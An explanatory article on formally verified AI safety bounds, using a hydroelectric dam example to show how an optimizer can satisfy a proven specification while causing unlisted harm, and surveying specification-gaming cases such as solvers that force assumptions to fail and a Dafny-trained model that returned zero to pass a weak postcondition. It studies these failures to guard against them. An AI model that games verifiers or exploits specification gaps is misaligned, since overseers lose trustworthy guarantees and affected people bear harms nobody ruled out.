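# Optimization within verified bounds and the gaming of incomplete safety specifications

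## What a verified safety bound covers and what it leaves to the optimizer

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Engineers apply it to aircraft controllers, railway systems and small pieces of critical software. Some AI researchers want to extend it to advanced AI by requiring proof, before an AI system's plan or program takes effect, that it stays within a formally stated safety limit. The plan can still do harm even if the proof is correct. The limit may not mention that kind of harm, the mathematical description of the world behind the proof may be wrong, or the proof may cover only the next month. These gaps matter more when the AI found its plan by searching for the highest score, because the search does not avoid harm that nobody ruled out, and a harmful plan sometimes scores best.

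### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave the proposal its usual form. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states formally which effects, or which probabilities of effects, are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that an output complies with the specification relative to the world model, or puts a sound bound on the probability that it does not. A bound is sound if the true probability under the world model is never higher than the bound.

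In the formal version, the verifier evaluates a policy, a rule that uses past observations and actions to choose what to do next. For each state and action, the world model returns a set of probability distributions over what may follow, rather than just one, because the modellers may not know which is right. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. How the AI came up with the policy doesn't matter, so an opaque neural network can qualify as readily as hand-written code. People don't need to follow the proof either, because a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it.

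Under Definition 3.1 of the paper, the world model should also cover all future effects of the AI system and its environment that are "relevant to the safety specification". If feasible, it should overapproximate them conservatively, which means allowing for at least everything that can really happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, gives the example of a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50. The claim is inexact, but as long as it is true, any proof that rests on it also holds for the real system.

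The word "relevant" considerably narrows what the model must include. If a specification concerns floods, the model must include whatever can cause a flood, but it can leave out fish.

### The decision problem

Write *a* for an output, *M* for the world model and *U* for the objective, the quantity that the AI maximizes. The AI's task is then:

maximize *U*(*a*) over all *a* in *S*, where *S* = { *a* : the verifier proves that *a* meets the specification relative to *M* }

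The safe set *S* excludes outputs that comply with the specification if no attempt to prove their compliance succeeds. With a probabilistic specification, an output *a* belongs to *S* when the verifier proves that the probability of a violation is at most *p*, the risk budget, under every distribution that *M* allows. A sample specification in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets *p* at 10⁻⁴.

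A proof establishes that *a* is a member of *S*, but not which member the AI will choose. Thousands of outputs may have equally valid certificates, and *U* determines the choice among them. *U* appears nowhere in the formal definition of a guaranteed safe system. The framework's defenders consider this an advantage, because the guarantee then does not depend on trusting the AI's goals. But the guarantee is also the same whether an output was chosen at random or found by a powerful search, even though the actual danger can be very different.

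Suppose that *S* contains 10,000 outputs and that 50 of them do serious harm of a kind the specification does not cover. A random draw is harmful in this way 0.5% of the time. If those 50 have the highest scores, an AI that reliably finds the maximum picks a harmful output every time. If the harm lowers the score, the AI may never pick one. The certificate is the same in all these cases. The outcome depends on how the unlisted harm relates to *U* among the highest-scoring outputs, which the verifier does not examine.

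An *optimizer* is any process that searches a set of options for the one that scores highest on an objective. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the search selects for the objective, compared with a draw from a *base distribution*, such as the actions human operators would ordinarily take. In the earlier example, the lottery exerts none and the perfect maximizer exerts a great deal. The search can also run against the verifier. Dalrymple wanted AI systems to connect directly to the proof checker and revise their outputs until they pass, so what the checker lets through may partly shape the final output.

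*Specification gaming* means satisfying a specification as written but in a way its writers did not intend, whether or not the system knows this. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal in ordinary cases may stop tracking it once it is optimized. Dalrymple and colleagues take the law as a warning about their own framework. Because "harm" is hard to formalize, specifications will often use a proxy for it, and a proxy that works in normal situations may fail when a strong planner optimizes for it. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate.

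Goodhart's law needs some adapting to apply to safety specifications, because it usually describes a measure that has become the target. A safety specification is a limit that only excludes options. It can be met in full, as Dalrymple and colleagues require, whereas the optimizer always favours a higher score on the objective. Optimization puts pressure on the safety measure indirectly, when keeping the real danger low would lower that score more than keeping the measured danger low.

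### A dam run for revenue

Suppose an AI operates a hydroelectric dam upstream of a town, and a verifier must certify each of its schedules before the gates move.

| Part | In the dam example |
|---|---|
| Output *a* | A schedule of turbine flows and gate openings, hour by hour, for 30 days |
| Objective *U* | Expected revenue from electricity over those 30 days |
| World model *M* | Rainfall and inflow (a set of possible distributions), reservoir level, gate behaviour, river level as far as the town, electricity prices |
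| Modelled flood | Water enters the town when the river passes 6 metres at the town gauge |
| Safety specification | The probability that water enters the town within 30 days is at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Verified horizon | The end of day 30, the last moment to which the guarantee applies |
| Left out of *M* | Wear on the earth embankment that protects the town; wildlife; people on the riverbed; everything after day 30 |

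Electricity prices peak in the morning and evening, so a profitable schedule holds water back for much of the day and releases it through the turbines in two bursts. It also keeps the reservoir high when possible, because water that falls further yields more energy. The river below the dam rises and falls by two metres twice a day but stays well under the 6-metre mark. The verifier finds a valid proof, but the schedule can still cause harm in three separate ways.

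The sudden drops in the river strand fish, and the sudden rises catch anglers on gravel banks. The specification permits both because it has no clause about how fast the level may change. *M* predicts the river level correctly at every hour, so better hydrology would not expose the problem. Neither would a runtime monitor, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends for deployed systems. The monitor hands control to a more conservative policy when observations diverge from the model's predictions, and here they match.

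**The model predicts wrongly, or omits something.** Soaking and draining the embankment twice a day weakens it, and one evening it gives way with the river at 5 metres. Water enters the town, which the specification forbids, yet the proof relative to *M* remains valid. The embankment's strength is an *omitted variable*, meaning that the AI's output affects it but the world model does not represent it. A more ordinary error would be a set of rainfall distributions based on old records that leaves out the storms of the present climate. In both cases *M* does not meet the requirement in Definition 3.1, since embankments and storms are clearly relevant to flooding, but somebody has to notice the failure because it does not show in the proof.

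Critics of the framework concentrate on this route. In an essay that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length, Andrew Dickson points out that the guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered its onboard software running as designed, not the physical process of landing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs took for granted. They answer that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts those assumptions where people can inspect them. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers testing alone, but a model of a particular river can still be wrong when its assumptions are open to inspection.

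A conservative model helps more. If *M* allows for a wider range of storms and for an embankment of uncertain strength, the proof is more likely to hold for the real river, but fewer schedules will pass and the dam will earn less. The modellers can also estimate how far to trust *M*. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a specification proved over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Thirty days of hourly steps make *n* = 720. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 0.9999⁷²⁰, or about 0.93. That leaves up to a 7 per cent chance that the model is wrong, some seventy times the verified bound on the probability of a flood. If engineers measured ε on schedules that human operators have run, the estimate may not hold for an unusual schedule that the optimizer finds while searching for revenue.

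**The guarantee has ended.** The schedule leaves the reservoir almost full on the evening of day 30. When a storm arrives on day 31, the operators have to open the gates, and the town floods. The schedule still met the specification, which covered only the 30 days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited period, after which it must either pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. But the safe mode starts from the state the last schedule left, which here is an almost full reservoir with a storm coming.

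A real disaster could combine these routes, as when a storm on day 31 hits a weakened embankment. It is still useful to distinguish them because each needs a different fix. Protecting the anglers requires another clause in the specification, accounting for the embankment requires another variable in the model, and preventing the flood on day 31 requires a longer horizon or a limit on how full the reservoir may be when the horizon ends.

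### Errors in the proof or the checker

None of this involves a faulty proof. If a bug led the verifier to certify a schedule whose flood probability under *M* was actually 1 in 50, that schedule would not belong to *S*, and the verifier would need to be fixed. Small, heavily tested proof checkers make such bugs unlikely.

Some failures that look like checker errors come from the specification or the model instead. *Containment verification* is the attempt to prove that the software between an AI agent and the outside world blocks forbidden actions, whatever the agent's goals. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a case in which part of the safety specification is vacuous, meaning that it holds trivially and rules out nothing. The verifier accepts the proof, three further audit checks pass, and the running system goes unmonitored. In the dam example, the equivalent would be a flood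 clause tied to a gauge reading that never changes in *M*, so that every schedule passes. The logic is sound, but the fault lies in what the engineers asked the verifier to prove. The paper proposes an extra check that each safety claim applies to situations the system can actually reach. Its main theorem holds for a formal state machine, not for the Python program that runs in practice, so any difference between the two is a failure of the model.

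### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds an attempt to build tools for this kind of guarantee through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned in 2024 for it to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI that would help experts write world models and specifications, find proofs, and let another AI system act only within the proven limits. The plan had three strands, covering tools, machine learning and applications. Suggested uses included power grids and supply chains, and the dam would also have been a suitable application.

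The machine-learning strand ended in 2025. ARIA had planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the AI capabilities that the gatekeeper needed. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that the leading AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of those capabilities without ARIA's help. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann became director.

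In version 2.0 of the *Safeguarded AI* programme thesis (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into tools and made cybersecurity the initial focus, with energy, transport and other physical systems to follow as the tools mature. She also judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. Evidence from HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, supports starting with software. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attack by hired testers, including on a manned helicopter. Since the new thesis appeared, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call has invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will try to break what they build.

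Ammann expects the remaining risk to collect in those assumptions. As proof search scales up, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so part of the programme builds tools that help people find edge cases and hidden premises. In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple had stressed a benefit of scaling up proof search: a proof checker is much harder for an AI in training to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case and a test suite covers only some. He is right about tests, but faster proving also changes what the safe set contains in practice. When a proof took experts months or years, they mostly worked on designs they already considered sensible. Once a machine can certify thousands of candidates in an afternoon, the set will include many that no engineer has looked at, and the optimizer will choose among those too, based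 on its objective.

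## Harm that the specification permits

Some certified schedules that no engineer has looked at would appal the people who wrote the specification. A specification is *incomplete* if its safe set *S* overlaps *R*, the set of all outputs its authors would reject on seeing the consequences. To separate this failure from errors in the world model *M*, the definition counts only outputs that comply in the actual river as well as in *M*. It therefore includes a schedule that leaves the river dead, which breaks no rule, but excludes the burst embankment, because water in the town breaks the rule.

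A better proof cannot make a specification complete. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities, separates verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). An incomplete specification fails validation even if every certificate issued under it is correct.

### When an incomplete specification does damage

Almost every specification is incomplete, but most of the gaps never matter. For example, the dam's flood limit permits a schedule that releases the whole reservoir without running it through the turbines, slowly enough to flood nobody, and leaves only mud behind the dam. The people who wrote the limit would reject this schedule at once, but an AI that maximizes revenue will never choose it, because water that bypasses the turbines earns nothing.

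The trouble starts when an option that the authors would reject outscores every option they would accept. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

1. People value some feature of the world that neither the specification nor the objective mentions.
2. Among the high-scoring options, giving up some of that feature raises the objective.
3. The optimizer can make the trade: its search finds the option, the verifier certifies it and the equipment can carry it out.
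4. The optimizer always takes the higher score.

The optimizer therefore keeps giving up the feature as long as doing so gains anything, even £1, because the feature has no assigned value.

In the dam example, the specification requires the probability of a flood to stay below 1 in 1,000 but does not protect life in the river. The most profitable schedule shuts the turbines overnight to save water for the morning price peak. The river below the dam then drains almost dry, and fish eggs and insects on the exposed gravel die. After a month of such nights, little is left alive, even though the flood limit has been met throughout.

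The safety rule covers only floods and the objective covers only revenue, so neither protects the river's ecology. Whether harming the river raises revenue depends on power prices and turbine capacity. Suppose the river needs 10 cubic metres of water per second for eight hours each night. That water generates about 35 megawatt-hours if it falls 50 metres through turbines that are 90 per cent efficient. If power sells for £40 per megawatt-hour at night and £120 at the peak, holding the water back until morning earns an extra £2,800 a night, or about £85,000 over the 30 days. The river survives by chance if the price is flat or the turbines already run at full capacity during the peaks, because holding the water back then earns nothing extra.

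The optimizer can also make this trade. The gates can close fully, and holding back one night's water barely raises a large reservoir, so the schedule passes verification. A pipe through the dam that nobody can shut would keep the river from running dry under any schedule. Human operators might never have tried to drain the river, out of habit or because they fish there. The optimizer will drain it for the £85,000 unless someone designs it to accept less than the maximum.

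### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

Of the four premises, the trade-off seems the most likely to fail in practice, since an unmentioned feature could just as easily increase with revenue as decrease. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect the feature to decrease, because the things people value compete for the same resources.

In their model, a state of the world *s* is a list of *L* attributes, each of which people value. Let *V* be the value people place on the whole state, and keep *U* for the objective the AI maximizes. *V* rises whenever any attribute rises. The physically possible states are those where *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, and *C* also rises with every attribute, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers make *U* depend on only *J* of the attributes, where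 *J* is smaller than *L*. From an initial state, the AI changes the world continuously, passing only through possible states, until *U* approaches its highest attainable value or grows without limit.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the AI could lower it slightly and use the room this frees under the constraint to raise an attribute that *U* mentions. That would increase *U*, so the state would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that it may not be bad, since an attribute's floor can be tolerable.

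Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective is bad. For any level of value *u*, however low, the optimization will eventually bring *V* down to *u* or below, provided that the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective and every *u* if and only if the possible states worth at least *u* always form a compact set (here, one that is closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The result holds whatever search method the AI uses.

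This condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the value gained per unit of room it uses up, (∂*V*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*). If every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, then, under some technical assumptions, the sets are compact and over-optimization is certain.

A two-attribute version of the dam shows the effect. The dam has 16 units of water a day. It sends *r* units through the turbines at peak times and releases *e* units overnight for the river, so *r* + *e* ≤ 16. Each doubling of either amount is worth one point to people, so the total value to them is *V* = log₂ *r* + log₂ *e*. The objective is *r* alone. The human operators used to release 12 units overnight.

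| Peak water *r* (the objective) | Overnight water *e* | Value to people *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 5.58 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 5.58 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 |
| 15.9 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 15.99 | 0.01 | −2.64 |

At first the AI benefits people, because the operators had been forgoing revenue from the river. Past the halfway point it does harm, and the last steps lose the most value relative to what they gain. Going from 15 units to 15.9 raises the objective by 6 per cent but lowers value by more than three points, and the next step lowers value by another three points for a gain of about half a per cent. Anyone who tested the system only during the early improvement would have concluded that revenue was a good guide to value.

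The example also illustrates the theorem's conditions. If the gates leaked 4 units a night whatever the AI did, the process would stop in the third row, no worse than where it began. If a unit of overnight water were always worth exactly as much to people as a unit at the peak, *V* would be *r* + *e* and draining the river would cause no net loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they include only revenue and engagement in the objective because these are easier to measure. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens when the objective contains any other pair of the four.

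The model assumes that *C* rises with every attribute, so nothing people value can help produce anything else they value. On a real river, a wetland upstream can shelter birds and also smooth the flow into the reservoir, and a revenue maximizer would then have a reason to keep it. "Eventually" can also mean very different lengths of time. A weak optimizer might spend years in the first two rows of the table, while a strong one can reach the last row in its first plan. The theorem therefore supports the trade-off premise where resources are scarce and shared, as water is, but does not establish it everywhere.

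### Their remedies

One remedy is to forbid the AI to change any unmentioned attribute, so that gains in the objective are real gains. In the dam example, this would fix the overnight release at 12 units, and since all the water is already in use, revenue could not rise. It is also hard in practice, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, to make a machine leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

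The other remedy is for people to check the state of the world regularly and change the objective or switch the AI off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an AI that may destroy an unmentioned attribute for an infinitesimal gain can do unlimited damage before anyone checks. The best guaranteed result then comes from switching it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it gives up one attribute only to gain in another. People can then put the most sensitive attributes into the objective, let the AI improve things for a while, and revise. In the table, peak water starts three times as sensitive as overnight water, so revenue is the right objective until the two are equal at 8 units each, when someone has to step in. This works only if people check often enough to keep up with the changes the AI makes, and the AI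 does not obstruct them. Monthly reviews of the dam would be far too infrequent to protect fish eggs, which a single dry night can kill.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the objective includes only the most sensitive and least sensitive attributes at each step, and the AI holds everything else constant, the process converges on the best possible state. But this result requires the assumptions of both remedies, and people can't compute the sensitivity of an attribute they haven't thought of.

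### When the constraint leaves something out

In the model, the objective omits a feature. In a verified system, the specification can still cover that feature, and a clause that does so raises the feature's minimum level. If the verifier requires at least 4 units of overnight water, the AI stops at the third row of the table. The river then gets less water than under the human operators, but *V* returns to 5.58, even though the objective still omits the river.

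Leaving a feature out of the specification does no damage if the objective gives it the right weight. An AI that maximized *V* itself would settle at 8 and 8 with no constraint. The feature is in danger when both the specification and the objective omit it. Adding it to the specification takes less knowledge than adding it to the objective. To include the river in the objective, designers must decide how many megawatt-hours a living trout is worth at every level of trout, whereas for the specification they need only think of the river and choose a safe minimum.

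The specification's writers still have to think of each feature that needs protection. Theorem 2 applies if even one attribute with a low enough floor goes unmentioned, so a specification that covers nineteen features well still leaves an omitted twentieth unprotected.

### The case for coarse prohibitions

A short list of limits might still be enough if the aim is only to prevent catastrophe. Dalrymple, writing online as davidad, put this idea at the centre of an early plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. His *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerned with what is required or forbidden) is that people can find a set of features of possible futures that they can understand, and that keeping all of these features close to zero is technically feasible and makes it very likely that humanity survives. *Safety First*, an essay that Dalrymple endorsed,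 presents this as separating two goals, since avoiding terrible outcomes may be a much easier problem than getting everything people want.

Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, give Dalrymple's example that you can be confident your hearing is safe if the sound pressure stays below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music. Sound can damage the ear only through pressure, so this one limit covers all music, including anything a malicious composer might write. The 6-metre mark at the town gauge is a similar limit, as long as the embankment holds. Dalrymple also compared the approach to law, which has reduced bad behaviour by setting clear limits without first settling what a good life is.

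This does not refute the argument about unmentioned features. On this view, an optimizer may sacrifice many of them, including the fish, but the catastrophic losses can all be ruled out. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the related tactic of using *conservative* safety conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and so also exclude many harmless options. For the dam, the specification could require the river to stay within 20 centimetres of its natural level. That would protect the trout and the anglers without anyone having to understand either, but it would cost considerable revenue.

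For advanced AI in general, Dalrymple hoped to define the prohibitions in terms of *boundaries*. A person, an animal or an organization has an inside and an outside, which affect each other through a layer of variables described mathematically as a Markov blanket. The AI would be forbidden to force its way across this boundary. Dalrymple called this his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency" in a comment on *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, an essay on using the concept as a minimal morality for the first powerful AI systems. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, he thought the rule would protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

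The same essay gives a counterexample in which an AI takes over running the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to manage without it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone starves, though the AI has crossed no boundary. One commenter replied that the AI had in effect promised its support, and that breaking a promise on which people have built their lives is a kind of theft. That may be right as ethics, but the specification then needs a clause about dependence, which the idea of a boundary did not supply. Surgery raises the opposite problem, because surgeons cut into people for good reasons. Consent deals with most such cases, though the same commenter added that it does not always excuse a violation.

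Persuasion may be even harder to handle. A commenter on Dalrymple's 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* described AI-generated propaganda that drives people effectively insane, and asked how any formal rule could distinguish manipulation from honest argument without a full account of human values. Dalrymple answered that his system would output only a plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, with no moral arguments. It would also penalize plans that push the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI, and its world model would be deliberately agnostic about what people decide, which should make interfering with them unattractive. The commenter was not satisfied, because anything useful an AI does changes the future in countless ways, and it was unclear how to define a penalty that would allow the useful changes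 but block the propaganda. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same difficulty in their first remedy.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI can follow respectable moral rules against harm and still be unsafe. Many moral theories with such rules treat causing harm as much worse than failing to do good. Since every human life contains some suffering, an AI that followed one of these theories could conclude that creating people is wrong, and might even disable humanity to avoid being used to help create more of them. This is a strong objection to guiding an AI by a moral theory. It is weaker against a specification that explicitly requires human survival, because the verifier would reject that plan whatever reasoning led to it.

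His remarks on absolute prohibitions are more accurate. Almost every action has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such actions permits almost nothing. A probability threshold avoids that problem, but it is bound to be somewhat arbitrary, and it does not rank the options that exceed it. Suppose a storm has made a flood more likely than 1 in 1,000 under every schedule. The safe set is then empty, and the specification provides no basis for preferring a flood on one street to a flood across the whole town.

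Coarse prohibitions seem most convincing for harms that must pass through something measurable, as deafness does, and least convincing for slow dependence and persuasion, which can arise through ordinary, welcome transactions. How long the prohibitions must hold also matters. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding rules good enough for a few weeks, and warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet he had suggested a time limit of "some number of decades" for the top-level policy in the original plan. A commenter on that plan noted that the search for a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem the policy must satisfy.

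### Searching for loopholes before use

People writing a specification can look for its gaps before an optimizer exploits them. Dalrymple's plan included *elicitors*, AI services that help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some of them would instead generate futures that satisfy every current rule but that people would still strongly disapprove of. People would look at the simulated result and say what is wrong with it, and the specification's writers would add a clause. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple limits this feedback to finding forgotten safety properties. An AI trained to win approval for its plans could learn to produce ones that merely look good.

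Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems also generate cases that satisfy one candidate specification but violate another. Suppose the people specifying the dam's flow are choosing between two similar requirements, "the flow never drops below 10 cubic metres per second" and "the average daily flow is at least 10 cubic metres per second". A schedule that runs at 30 for eight hours and at zero for sixteen meets the second but not the first, and an ecologist who sees it will know to keep the first.

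Song and colleagues list scalable methods for finding specification loopholes among their research priorities. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its flaws, usually targets the finished system. They urge researchers to attack the specification as well, because a specification that works in training and testing may still reward unacceptable behaviour in new circumstances. They pose much of this as open questions, which suggests that there was no established method in 2025.

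Which outputs reviewers examine matters as much as how many they examine. In the earlier example of a safe set of 10,000 outputs, suppose 50 do serious unlisted harm. Reviewers who simulate 100 outputs at random have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none of the 50. If the harmful outputs are also the most profitable, reviewers who start at the top of the revenue ranking will find one immediately. A loophole search should therefore use the same objective as the system being constrained, and the specification's writers should repeat the search after every new clause, since each clause changes the system's best option.

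The reviewers also have to recognize the harm when they see it. The dam's world model doesn't include fish, so an elicitor working inside it can't show that fish would die. It can show the river level falling close to zero at three in the morning, but only a reviewer who knows rivers would recognize that this could kill fish and object.

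## Documented cases of formal specifications met in unintended ways

Most famous examples of specification gaming involve no proof. In the best-known example, an AI that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The points were a reward function, a score for the AI to maximize. Nobody had formally specified a proper race or checked that the boat was running one. Other well-known examples are programs that pass a set of tests without doing the job. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) even defines specification gaming in terms of an objective function.

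Cases with a formal specification and a formal check are rarer, and several don't involve AI. They are more like the dam case, though, because the output did comply with the specification. In some, a solver or a trained model found a gap in the specification by searching. In others, people made a mistake or deliberately looked for a gap.

### Making the assumption fail

In *reactive synthesis*, a solver builds a controller from a specification of how it should behave over time. Engineers specify an assumption *A* about the environment and a guarantee *G* that the controller must deliver, and the solver searches for a controller that makes "if *A*, then *G*" true whatever the environment does. In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a controller can succeed either by delivering *G* or by forcing the environment to violate *A*.

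*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares a system that meets its specification in an unintended way to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by working hard for the win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes so that the promise no longer applies.

Their formal example has an environment that sends requests and a system that grants them. The assumption has two parts: the environment never permanently stops sending requests, and after each request it sends no other until it receives a grant. The guarantee is that the system grants every request at the next step. A system that never grants anything meets this specification. After the first request, the environment can either send no more requests, which violates the first part of the assumption, or send another without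 having received a grant, which violates the second. The assumption is false either way, so the specification holds.

Many synthesis tools use a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), which solvers can handle efficiently, and the rules for GR(1) block this trick. The controller must keep its safety guarantees (that something bad never happens) at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. The idle system breaks its guarantee one step after the first request, before the environment has broken any assumption, so it no longer satisfies the specification. But Bloem and colleagues show that the trick works again if the guarantee is changed slightly to require that the system *eventually* grant every request. The system then never reaches a point where it has definitely failed, so it can again satisfy the specification by doing nothing.

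Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, ran a solver on a problem of this kind. Two robots share a maze of two rows and three columns, with walls that let them change rows only in the middle column. They cannot occupy the same cell. The solver controls one robot, which must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The environment controls the other robot, which the specification assumes will keep returning to the lower left and upper right corners. Without that assumption the problem has no solution, because the other robot could stay in the middle column forever.

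The obvious strategy is to take turns, but the solver, a standard tool called slugs, found another. Its robot waited for the other to reach the upper row, then moved into the lower left corner and stayed there. The other robot could never visit that corner again, so the assumption failed and the specification was satisfied. If the other robot didn't move at the start, the solver's robot parked in the middle passage instead. In both cases, the solver's robot also stopped doing its own job.

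The solver produced an exploit simply by accepting the first kind of strategy that satisfied the formula, without maximizing a score. The exploit was also the simpler solution. In the small maze, the blocking strategy had 10 states and the turn-taking strategy had 46. In a maze with twenty rows, they had 64 and 5,799 states, and the solver took 21 seconds to find the blocking strategy and 201 seconds to find the turn-taking one. The usual algorithm returned a blocking strategy in every version of the maze where blocking was possible, so an engineer who preferred fast tools and compact controllers would have gotten the exploit each time.

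Majumdar and colleagues fix this by requiring a *non-conflicting* strategy, which always leaves the environment some way to meet its assumptions. This requirement can't be written as another clause about what happens, because it concerns what could still happen. If the other robot never returns to its corner, the record of its moves doesn't show whether it was blocked. Their new algorithm found the turn-taking strategy, but ran about ten times slower than the usual one on the taller mazes.

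They acknowledge that the repair assumes the environment can use whatever opening the controller leaves. If the other robot had to return to the lower left to recharge before it could reach the upper right, the turn-taking strategy would block it, and the solver would not detect the problem because the model doesn't include the robot's battery.

Engineers can also look for the weakness before synthesis. Bloem and colleagues describe one check that swaps the roles and tests whether the environment can meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. If it can, no controller can break them. The maze results support this. When Majumdar and colleagues let the second robot move two steps at a time and jump over the first, blocking became impossible and the usual algorithm returned proper strategies. However, the condition is strict, and many reasonable specifications fail it. *Low-Effort Specification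 Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a less strict method that computes the positions from which a controller could break the safety assumptions, so that designers can compare them with what they expected.

The dam would have the same weakness if its flood limit applied only while the town gauge kept reporting. A release of water that swept the gauge away would satisfy the limit. A related fault needs no action by the controller. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system with guarantees that hold only for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If a 100th plane arrives, the system can stop serving all planes without violating the specification.

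### Vacuous passes in model checking

*Model checking* is an older and more common technique, in which a program examines every state a model of a design can reach and decides whether a formula holds. Suppose the formula is that every request eventually receives a grant, but a wiring error prevents requests from ever arriving. The formula passes vacuously because there are no requests to grant.

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20 per cent of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. These problems were ordinary engineering mistakes hidden by the logic, not the result of a solver searching for loopholes.

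A tool can detect a vacuous pass by changing the formula and checking it again. It replaces "eventually receives a grant" with something impossible, so the formula can hold only if no request ever arrives. If the altered formula still passes, the original pass did not depend on grants. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to a richer logic in *Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (1999). The tool replaces each part of a formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and a part that makes no difference to the result is suspect. The tool can also produce an example run in which every part matters, for an engineer to read.

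The same check would catch the idle system and the blocking robot. The assumption fails in all their runs, so the specification would still hold if its guarantee were replaced by "false". The check would miss a robot that took turns in some runs and blocked in others, but the non-conflicting condition rules out that robot too.

Automated tools can find vacuous passes fairly easily, but specifications that impose real but far too weak requirements are harder to detect.

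### Weak postconditions

A specification for a verified program usually consists of a *precondition*, which the input is assumed to meet, and a *postcondition*, which the output must meet. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks such conditions for every possible input. For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write Dafny programs for competition-style problems. The model received full reward if its program verified and a small part of it if the program only compiled. Tan's software rejected programs that altered the given conditions or contained instructions to skip verification.

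The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 during training. Tan then read the programs logged for five of those problems. One was a packing puzzle about cowbells, and its postcondition required only that the answer be at least zero. The trained model's program, a single line that returned zero for any input, passed verification. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the program just called that function.

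The cowbell program is the worse of the two. It is useless, and it is a clear case of a formal specification met in an unintended way by a model trained to meet it. The farm program returns the right area every time, but it failed as a training exercise because the model got its reward without having to work anything out.

Five problems are not enough to estimate a rate of gaming, but Tan's next step gives some indication of how common the faults were. Tan had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, score a wider collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness to the plain-language problem, leaked answers and difficulty. Filtering left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from the source used in the first experiment. When Tan trained on the filtered tasks, the best held-out reward was 0.247, down from 0.581. This drop doesn't measure gaming, because the filter removed easy tasks as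 well as faulty ones.

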